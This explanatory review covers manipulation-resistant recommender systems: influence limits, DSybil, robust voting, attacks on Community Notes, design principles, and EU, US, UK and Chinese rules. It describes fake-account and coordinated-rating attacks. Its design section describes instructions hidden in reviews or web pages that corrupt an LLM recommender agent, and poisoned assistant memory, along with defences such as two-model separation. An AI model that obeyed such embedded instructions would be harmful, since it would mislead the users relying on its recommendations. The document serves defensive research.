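In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), Resnick and Sami describe the influence limiter, an algorithm they introduced in 2007. It gives each rater a small initial reputation, which grows when the rater's ratings improve the predictions for a particular person.

Suppose the system predicts with probability $p$ that Tom will like a film. Vera's rating of the film would change this to $q$ if the system trusted her completely. If her reputation is $R$, the prediction moves only part of the way:

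$$p' = p+\min(1,R)\,(q-p)$$

Tom then watches the film and reports $y=1$ if he liked it or $y=0$ if he didn't. With squared error as the measure of accuracy, Vera's reputation changes by the amount her rating reduced the error:

$$R \leftarrow R+(y-p)^2-(y-p')^2$$

Every rater starts with a reputation of $c/n$, where $n$ is the number of fake accounts the platform wants to withstand and $c$ is the total damage it will accept. A platform that wants to limit ten fake accounts to a total damage of 1, equivalent to one completely wrong prediction, would start each rater at 0.1.

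In the first round, the prediction for Tom is 0.5 and Vera's rating would raise it to 0.9. With a reputation of 0.1, she moves it only to 0.54. Tom likes the film, so the squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.212 and her reputation rises to 0.138.

In the second round, a film company pays Vera to praise a bad film. The prediction again starts at 0.5. With full trust, her rating would raise it to 0.9, but it rises only to 0.555. Tom dislikes the film, so the error rises from 0.25 to 0.308, compared with 0.81 if Vera had full trust. Her reputation falls to 0.080.

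A rating can never increase the error by more than the rater's current reputation, so reputation can't fall below zero. Each account can therefore do at most $c/n$ more harm than good, and $n$ accounts together can do at most $c$ more. This holds however many honest raters there are. It also means that raters who want as much influence as possible should rate honestly.

### The price of protection

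The influence limiter also limits the influence of honest raters. If every round went as well as Vera's first, she would need eight ratings to reach full influence. To withstand 1,000 fake accounts instead of ten, the platform would have to start her at 0.001, and she would need 22 ratings.

The influence limiter discards at most an amount of information proportional to $\log(n/c)$ from each honest rater. Resnick and Sami proved in 2008 that no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case. Their proof uses attackers who rate at random. Some of them will be right several times by luck, and the system can't tell them from well-informed raters until it has many ratings, so it must limit the influence of both.

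A recommender that could withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts would therefore have to ignore everyone, which would make it useless. The price of an account matters even to a platform that does not try to find fakes, because it determines how many fake accounts, $n$, the platform has to withstand. Limiting influence also discards a small part of what someone who rates hundreds of films contributes, while someone who rates five a year may never have much influence.

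### Trusting only votes that help

*DSybil* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2009) can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts over time, as long as no more than $M$ of them vote on any one item. It is designed for sites like Digg, where users voted for news stories they found interesting. For each reader, DSybil keeps a separate trust score for every voter, starting at zero.

At first Tom gets random stories. Suppose he likes one that two unknown accounts voted for. DSybil splits an initial trust of 0.5 between them and then doubles each share, so each account has 0.5. When both accounts vote for another story, their combined trust reaches the threshold of 1 and DSybil recommends the story. If Tom dislikes it, each account loses half its trust.

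Voters gain nothing when Tom likes a story that had already reached the threshold. Otherwise fake accounts could build up trust by voting for obvious hits, which doesn't help him. This rule can also hurt honest voters, because fakes can get a good story over the threshold first and so prevent them from earning trust. Yu and colleagues prove that their balance between these risks is nonetheless the best possible, apart from a constant factor. The expected number of bad recommendations is at most of the order of

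$$D\log M$$

where $D$ is the smallest number of like-minded honest users who between them voted for a large share, such as 60%, of the stories Tom would like. $D$ tends to be small because a few enthusiasts vote for a great many stories. Because of the logarithm, an increase from ten million to ten billion fake votes per story raises the bound by only about 40%.

In simulated attacks on a year of Digg data, about 12% of DSybil's recommendations were bad even when each story had ten billion fake votes and an average of 1,239 honest ones. The figure fell to 4% if the reader had already used DSybil for a month when the attack began. To keep the number of fake votes below ten billion, the site could require every voting account to solve a one-minute puzzle each week. An attacker would then need about a million hijacked computers to exceed that limit. DSybil only handles items that are either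 good or bad for a given reader, so it doesn't suit a shop with five-star ratings.

### Scores that one vote can't move far

The influence limiter and DSybil learn from each reader's reactions, so a site that publishes one score for everybody needs another kind of limit. One option is the median, which resists extreme votes just as it resists extreme updates in federated training. If four people score a video 1, 2, 2 and 3 out of 100 and an attacker gives it 100, the average is 21.6 but the median is still 2. As long as attackers are a minority of an item's voters, they can't push its median outside the range of the honest votes.

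On most sites, however, many items have hardly any votes. If the attacker gives a video 100 and nobody else has scored it, its median is 100. A median can also be unstable when many people vote. If half of them give 0 and half give 100, one more vote can decide the median.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, solve both problems by adding a pull towards zero. Their score is the value of $z$ that minimises

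$$\frac{z^2}{2L}+\sum_n |z-\theta_n|$$

where $\theta_n$ is voter $n$'s score. Every vote pulls on the result with the same force, however extreme it is, while the first term pulls back harder as $z$ moves away from zero. Removing any one voter changes the result by at most $L$. With $L=1$, the video with five votes still scores 2, but the one that only the attacker has scored gets 1 instead of 100.

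This protection also slows the rise of good videos' scores. If everyone who watches an excellent video gives it 60, it needs 60 votes before its score reaches 60. And because the limit applies per account, not per person, someone with 100 accounts could raise an otherwise unrated video's score to 100.

People also use rating scales differently, so one person's 60 may be another's 90. The full method, Mehestan, puts voters' scores on a common scale by comparing how pairs of voters scored the same items. It limits each voter's influence on this step too, since an attacker could otherwise distort everyone's scores. In simulations with 150 honest voters and 300 items, these limits made the results more accurate when there were malicious voters and only slightly less accurate when there were none. When voters had very few items in common, a simpler method did better. The Tournesol project, in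 which volunteers compare YouTube videos to decide which ones deserve to be recommended, uses this kind of voting.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

X's Community Notes programme limits the influence of groups as well as individuals. Contributors write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X then fits a form of matrix factorisation to the ratings:

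$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $i_u$ is how generous rater $u$ is, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. If only one side likes a note, the product $f_u f_n$ accounts for most of the praise. The helpfulness score $i_n$ is high only if people with different viewpoints like the note. Under the main rule, X publishes a note if $i_n$ is at least 0.40 and $f_n$ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

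A thousand accounts with the same viewpoint therefore achieve little. But X infers viewpoints from past ratings, so one attacker can run accounts that seem to disagree. Selvam and colleagues simulated this on X's data. Fewer than ten coordinated ratings were enough to push over the threshold as many as 10.7% of notes with below-median scores, or 7.0% if the fake accounts were limited to the range of viewpoints they acquired in the simulation. Ten accounts and ten votes would cost about $30.50.

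This result applies only to the core formula, and X has other defenses, such as looking for accounts that rate in concert. In response to the study, X began comparing each note's score with a score based only on ratings it had requested from contributors, and withholding the note if the two differ too much. If each account had a 1% chance of being asked for a rating, the attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, at a cost of roughly $3,000. This estimate comes from a simple cost model, not from a test against attackers. Four of the study's seven authors work on Community Notes for X's parent company.

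Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated data with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. When coordinated raters made up about 20% of all raters, they could block all of one side's helpful notes by marking them down, without affecting the other side's notes. When the honest raters were polarised or preferred to rate notes from one side, as few as 5% could block 90% of the targeted notes.

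X removes raters who often disagree with the final decisions. In the simulations, this filter failed once about 12% of raters marked down every helpful note, because those raters had changed the decisions that the filter compared them with. X had about 1.15 million raters in mid-2025, so 5% would be 58,000 accounts, with phone costs of about $170,000 a month. Most sellers could not afford that, but a government could. The real threshold could be quite different, because Truong and colleagues had to invent the raters' behaviour.

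Community Notes also discards a lot of honest information. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that the penalty on $i_n$ has the same effect as starting every note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. If $\bar r$ is a note's average rating after subtracting the other terms and $k$ is the number of ratings, then

$$i_n=\bar r\,\frac{k}{k+9}$$

A note with $\bar r=0.6$ scores 0.32 after 10 ratings but 0.41 after 20. Of about 530,000 unpublished notes that met every other requirement of the core formula, a third would pass if they received enough further ratings of the same quality, but most never do. Among the older notes in this group, 69% got no more ratings from established raters after three days.

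Laprevotte proposes publishing a note as soon as the evidence for it is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for five notes that X has already published, with further checks to guard against hostile ratings. If X had used this method alongside its own rules, it would have published 39% more notes over about ten months. One established account could have blocked 5.6% of the notes it targeted instead of 24.4%, but five could have got 17.7% of the false notes they targeted published instead of 4.0%. A platform that changes how much evidence it requires may therefore only make one of these attacks harder by making the other easier.

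### Patient attackers and unusual tastes

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that Community Notes' current formula treats a new rater as politically neutral, and that apparently neutral raters affect a note's score most. Their alternative gives more influence to raters whose past ratings reflected a note's quality and not just its politics. On notes with many ratings, it needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the current formula's accuracy. It also weakened simulated coordinated attacks, but an attacker could still rate honestly for months and then use the extra influence on one important note.

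The influence limiter makes patient attackers improve some predictions before they can do harm, but it measures both the improvement and the harm by prediction error rather than money. A seller's accounts could earn influence by rating a hundred cheap cables accurately, then use it to promote one expensive phone. The Amazon customers who sell reviews already have suitable accounts. The limiter also counts only a rating's immediate effect. Resnick and Sami acknowledge that a rating can distort later predictions, and that an attacker who knows the algorithm can plan for this.

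Differences in taste are less of a problem for systems that keep separate trust scores for each reader. If Tom likes horror films and Anna hates them, Vera's ratings can be useful to him but misleading to her. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) describes limits on damage that hold for every group of honest users at once, even if their tastes are incompatible. A single score for everyone can't provide such limits. Agreement between people who usually disagree is reasonable evidence that a factual note is useful, but a music service that used the same rule would favour songs that nobody dislikes.

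People with rare interests also get less out of these systems. DSybil needs at least a few active voters who share the reader's taste. Under the regularised median, a good video in a language with few speakers may keep a score near zero because it never gets enough votes. Community Notes has a single viewpoint scale that mostly reflects politics. A note correcting a rumour about a small religious group therefore needs support from raters on both political sides, who may not know or care about the subject.

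More viewpoint scales might help, but Goyal and colleagues warn that a typical rater has rated less than 1% of notes, so the extra scales could reflect mostly noise. A platform could instead require fewer votes for items that interest few people, but an attacker can take over those items with the fewest accounts.

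## Design principles and legal duties for trustworthy systems

A platform needs rules for the whole system as well as defences for each part, because an attacker who is blocked at one entry point can try another. The research supports eight design principles, although nobody appears to have tested them all together:

- Treat all data from outsiders as untrusted.
- Record where data came from, so that it can be removed.
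- Keep instructions separate from content.
- Give agents and their memory the least access they need.
- Delay or cap the effect of new signals.
- Monitor for sudden changes.
- Test with realistic attackers before release.
- Let users see and correct what the system believes about them.

### Untrusted data and where it came from

A platform that treats outside data as untrusted has to check important claims against a source the seller doesn't control. Wang, Cui and colleagues suggest that recommender agents use structured tools to look up a product's attributes before recommending it. If a listing says that a bag weighs 600 grams, the shop can compare this with the weight its warehouse recorded, but it can't check a claim that the bag is comfortable against any record. The best evidence for this principle comes from Evidence-First Ranking, the short-video defence that scores the video itself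 and limits how much its title and cover can add to the score. Such checks take time and sometimes block honest sellers.

Some false data will get through, so the platform should store the account, date and source of each record, and whether a recommendation led to it. If investigators later find a group of fake accounts, the platform can delete their data and retrain the model. It can also give less weight to genuine purchases that resulted from the fake accounts' promotion.

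Retraining a large model takes a lot of computation. One way to reduce this is to train separate models on separate slices of the data, so that deleting a record affects only one of them. With 20 slices, removing one account means retraining about 5% of the system, but removing a campaign's 1,000 accounts, spread at random, would almost certainly mean retraining all of it. Other "unlearning" methods adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the deleted records. Wang, Cui and colleagues warn that current tests of these methods measure only the model's behaviour, so they can't guarantee that the data has no remaining influence. Detailed records of who did what are also a privacy risk.

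### Instructions, tools and memory

A platform can label a product review as outside content, but this helps only if the model then doesn't follow instructions in the review. A stricter design uses two models. One reads the review and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as price, size and rating, and the other sees only the form and chooses a product. The form has no field for an instruction to recommend a particular brand. A false rating still gets through, and the form leaves out useful details, such as a reviewer's warning that a pram doesn't fit through train doors. There is little evidence of how well this separation works in real recommenders. Microsoft uses it in Copilot together with other safeguards, so it is unclear how much the separation itself contributes.

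An agent that compares products has to read web pages, but it doesn't need to place orders or write to long-term memory. If it can't do either, an instruction hidden in a page can corrupt one answer but not later ones. Wang, Cui and colleagues recommend tracking where each memory came from, removing suspicious content, and making memories easy to correct or delete. They present these as research directions, not tested defences. Limiting access makes an assistant less convenient, because users have to repeat their preferences or approve each new memory. Users who get many approval requests may start to approve them without reading them.

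### Slower signals and earlier warnings

Delaying the use of new data gives a platform time to find fake data before it affects the ranking. Amazon took more than 100 days on average to delete fake reviews, so a rule that new reviews don't count for 30 days would have left a typical cheat with more than 70 days of benefit. If Amazon had found the reviews within 30 days, the rule would have removed the benefit entirely, so delay works best with fast detection.

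A cap limits how quickly an item can rise. If an item's daily views can at most double from one day to the next, an item with 100 views needs ten days to reach 100,000. This would be reasonable for kitchen equipment but too slow for a news feed in an emergency. The proofs behind influence limits are good evidence for capping what each account can do, but there is much less evidence for fixed waiting periods.

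Monitoring works best on obscure items. If a product normally gets four reviews a week and they arrive independently, the standard deviation is about two, so 12 fake reviews in one week put the total six standard deviations above normal. On a product that gets 400 reviews a week, the same 12 add only 0.6 standard deviations, too few to notice. Even if the alarm for a given product goes off in only one normal week in 10,000, a shop with a million products will have about 100 false alarms to check each week.

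A music service should also monitor the totals for each payee as well as each song. None of Michael Smith's songs looked unusual by itself, but the royalties all went to the same few people.

### Testing and correction

Before release, a platform should hire people to attack the system with roughly the access and budget of a real seller, and let them change tactics when a defence stops them. Wang, Cui and colleagues argue that current robustness measures mostly record whether recommendations got worse. For a recommender built on a language model, testers should also check whether it retrieved a corrupted page, followed an instruction in that page, or lost track of the user's request during a long conversation.

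*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between internal and external audits. Internal auditors can examine the code and training data before the system harms anyone, but they may be judging their own work. External auditors are more independent but usually have to wait until the system is public. For example, researchers who audited YouTube collected public data, classified videos as harmful or normal, and looked for patterns in the recommendations. A platform could combine some advantages of both by giving outsiders access to a test version, although this costs money and delays the launch.

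Users can sometimes spot manipulation that a platform can't. A person who has never bought fishing equipment will recognise that a fishing hobby in their profile is wrong, whether it came from a hijacked browser or a poisoned memory. Ge and colleagues describe systems that let people edit their profiles, delete past interactions or adjust the weight of features with sliders. Studies have found that such controls increase satisfaction and trust, but researchers have no standard way to measure how well they work. It is even less clear how many people would check their profiles regularly.

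User controls can also create risks. For example, if a friend-recommendation service lets users ask for women only, the results reveal the gender of everyone on the list. An attacker can learn how the system works by adjusting one setting at a time.

### Where the principles conflict

Publishing how a recommender works, as X did with its ranking code, helps both auditors and attackers. The best compromise is probably to tell everyone the main ranking factors and give auditors supervised access to the details. Exact detection thresholds should stay secret, because ordinary users have little use for them and attackers could use them to avoid detection.

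Privacy makes recommender systems harder to inspect. A platform can't measure whether it serves women worse than men if it doesn't know anyone's gender. Ge and colleagues also point out that people may hide their gender because they fear unfair treatment. Federated training can keep this information private, but it makes malicious updates harder to trace.

Strict filtering hurts newcomers, but weak filtering may hurt them too, because an attack can more easily change the recommendations of someone with a short history. A platform could let new accounts use the site normally while giving their ratings little weight in other people's recommendations. This would protect new customers from a wrongful ban, but it wouldn't help a new seller whose first buyers are also new.

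### The proposed "trilemma"

Some researchers suspect that one of these conflicts is unavoidable. Alohali (2026), in *Balancing Accuracy Robustness and Explainability in E-Commerce Recommender Systems*, proposes that a recommender with fixed resources can't maximise accuracy, robustness and explainability at once. Alohali tested three systems on Amazon reviews of electronics: TF-IDF, which matches the words in reviews; a form of matrix factorisation; and NeuMF, which adds a neural network. NeuMF was the most accurate, with the right product in its top ten 23.6% of the time, compared with 15.5% for matrix factorisation and 2.1% for TF-IDF.

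To attack NeuMF and matrix factorisation, Alohali added 20 fake profiles to 9,716 genuine ones, an attack size of 0.21%. Each fake profile gave the target five stars and 49 popular products one star. NeuMF then recommended the target to 17 of 1,000 users instead of seven. With matrix factorisation, the number of users predicted to give the target at least four stars rose from 544 to 801. TF-IDF doesn't rely on other users' ratings, so the attacker replaced words in the text with synonyms to push products down. The most effective version succeeded 76% of the time.

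The attack on TF-IDF also changed the explanations, which were lists of the words that had most influenced each recommendation. If $A$ and $B$ are the lists before and after the attack, their overlap is

$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The average overlap was 0.24, which means that two lists of ten words would share about four. Alohali compares this with 0.85 to 0.92 for unaltered text, but those figures come from earlier studies.

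The fall in overlap is weaker evidence of a special vulnerability than it looks, because an explanation made of words is likely to change when someone replaces the words. Random synonyms lowered the overlap almost as much, to 0.28. An explanation that changes under attack may also be working correctly. After the attack on NeuMF, the analysis showed that the target's identity had become the main reason for one recommendation, which would be a useful warning to an engineer.

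The trilemma itself is a conjecture:

$$\max_R\,[A(R)+\rho(R)+E(R)]\le C(B)$$

Here $A$, $\rho$ and $E$ are the accuracy, robustness and explainability of recommender $R$, and $C(B)$ is a limit that depends on the budget $B$. If each quality is scored from 0 to 1, the sum can't exceed 3 anyway, so the inequality means little unless $C(B)$ is much lower than 3. Alohali acknowledges that there is no proof, and the experiments don't show a clear trade-off. TF-IDF was by far the least accurate system, yet its explanations were less stable than those of NeuMF, the most accurate. The study better supports the modest recommendation that anyone who tests a recommender under attack should also test its explanations.

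### How the surveys rank the aims

Three surveys of trustworthy recommendation list mostly the same aims, but only Zhao, Chen and colleagues treat accountability and environmental impact as separate aims. None of the surveys ranks all the aims it lists.

Wang, Cui and colleagues come closest, because they would treat some aims as limits that a platform must not cross. If $Q$ is recommendation quality, $F$ is fairness and $\varepsilon$ is the privacy loss, a platform could choose the model $\theta$ that solves

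$$\max_{\theta}\;Q(\theta)+\lambda F(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \varepsilon(\theta)\le\varepsilon_{\max}$$

The weight $\lambda$ lets the platform trade some quality for fairness, but privacy loss must not exceed $\varepsilon_{\max}$, whatever the gain in quality. The suggested strict limits cover privacy leaks and factual errors, which can do serious harm or break the law. A cap on any one account's influence would also fit this approach.

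The surveys disagree about whether explanations help security. Zhao, Chen and colleagues cite research in which robustness and explainability tend to improve together. Wang, Cui and colleagues see an inherent conflict between the two, since explanations also inform attackers. Ge and colleagues make both points. Whether an explanation helps depends mostly on who receives it. An engineer looking for altered items needs a detailed explanation, while a shopper usually needs only the main reason.

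### The EU's Digital Services Act

European law turns several of these principles into duties. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms, except those run by small businesses, to explain in their terms the main factors behind their recommendations, why those factors matter, and how users can change them. It doesn't require them to publish code. The other relevant articles apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 38 requires these services to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. This protects privacy but doesn't necessarily improve security, because a recommender without profiling can still be easy to manipulate. For example, fake views can easily distort a list of the most popular videos.

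Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act is the most relevant to security. It requires very large services to assess serious risks from their systems, including their recommenders, at least once a year. They must also examine how fake accounts, automated use and other deliberate manipulation affect those risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and effective measures against the risks they find, which can include testing and changing the recommender. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

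The European Commission has now enforced the duty to assess risks by fining the shopping platform Temu €200 million. The Commission found that Temu's 2024 assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service (European Commission, 2026, *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*). It also concluded that Temu hadn't properly assessed how its recommenders and influencer programmes could spread illegal products (Slaughter and May, *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA*). Temu called the fine disproportionate and said that the decision didn't reflect its current systems (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*).

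In October the Commission accepted Temu's plan to fix the problem. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu will examine whether its recommenders spread illegal goods and whether sellers use its features to promote them. This is the clearest example so far of a regulator making an online marketplace study how its own system is manipulated. Temu may face periodic penalty payments if it doesn't comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026).

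The Temu fine was only the second under the DSA. The first, €120 million for X in December 2025, concerned its paid verification marks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. Neither platform was fined for letting fake accounts manipulate its recommendations.

Other cases concern recommenders that work as their designers intended. In February 2026, the European Commission criticised TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA* reports that the Commission wants TikTok to adapt its recommender and turn off infinite scroll. TikTok told Gizmodo that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" (*EU Says TikTok's Addictive Design Likely Violates the Law*). In November, the Commission added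 a preliminary finding on "rabbit holes". Attackers would probably find TikTok's feed harder to steer if it responded less to each interaction.

Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, argues that the Commission is beginning to challenge designs central to platforms' business models. She writes for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for stronger regulation. The pattern is real, but most of these cases are still preliminary, and companies can reply before any final decision.

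The case closest to fake-account security is the European Commission's case against Meta. On 3 December, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) said that Meta had failed to adopt or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk. A final decision could show how much detection the law requires, although the case concerns advertising and not ordinary recommendations. The investigation into TikTok and the Romanian election could show this more directly.

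### High-risk AI, fake reviews and ranking manipulation

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must have measures against poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. They must also limit feedback loops in systems that keep learning. The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

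Most recommenders fall outside Article 15. The high-risk list includes systems that target job advertisements or filter applicants, so it probably covers many job recommenders, but not those of ordinary shops or film services. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for systems such as recruitment tools, so developers can't rely on the original date. The article is too new for enforcement to have shown what counts as an "appropriate" defence.

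In the US, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule in force since October 2024 bans businesses from creating, selling or knowingly buying fake reviews. It also bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive, which covers the deals between Amazon sellers and real customers. The trade in fake followers and views is banned too when they misrepresent someone's influence for commercial purposes. Courts can impose penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. In December 2025 the FTC warned ten companies about possible violations, but these warnings don't show how courts will apply the rule.

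The size of the penalty matters less than the chance of paying it. If each fake review carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $50,000 penalty, the expected cost is $5 per review. The hypothetical seller who spends about $19 on a fake review and earns $8 per genuine sale would then need 3 extra sales to break even, up only slightly from 2.4. Sellers based abroad may face an even smaller risk.

Since April 2025, the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews and required businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove them. The US rule, by contrast, generally doesn't make a site liable for merely hosting fake reviews. The UK's competition authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court. In June 2025, Amazon settled an investigation under older law by promising the authority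 that it would improve its detection of fake reviews and punish sellers and reviewers who cheat.

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, prohibit companies from using recommendation algorithms to register false accounts, fake likes and comments, or manipulate rankings. Companies must let users turn off personalised recommendations and choose or delete the tags that describe them, which is close to the principle of letting users correct their profiles. Companies whose services can influence public opinion must also register their algorithms with the government. Regulators can order changes, suspend updates and impose fines of up to 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000). The fine is trivial for a large company, but a suspension could be very expensive. In November 2024, the authorities began a campaign to make platforms correct problems such as manipulated rankings.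 The same powers let the government influence what people see, so a platform that complies isn't necessarily more trustworthy to its users.

### Principles for each entry point

| Entry point | Most useful principles | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| User behaviour | Cap or delay new signals; monitor for sudden changes | Fairly strong for caps, which have proofs and some use in practice; weak for fixed delays |
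| Item content | Treat text and images as untrusted; keep instructions separate | Moderate: good offline results, but few tests against sellers who adapt |
| Assistant memory | Give the least access; record sources; let users correct memories | Weak: sensible proposals, with little published testing |
| Distributed training | Treat updates as untrusted; cap each device's influence | Weak: the median helped on film data but failed once 1% of devices were malicious |
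| The recommendations themselves | Delay or cap each person's effect on public lists | Strong in theory, because differential privacy gives a guarantee, but the noise can ruin recommendations of obscure items |
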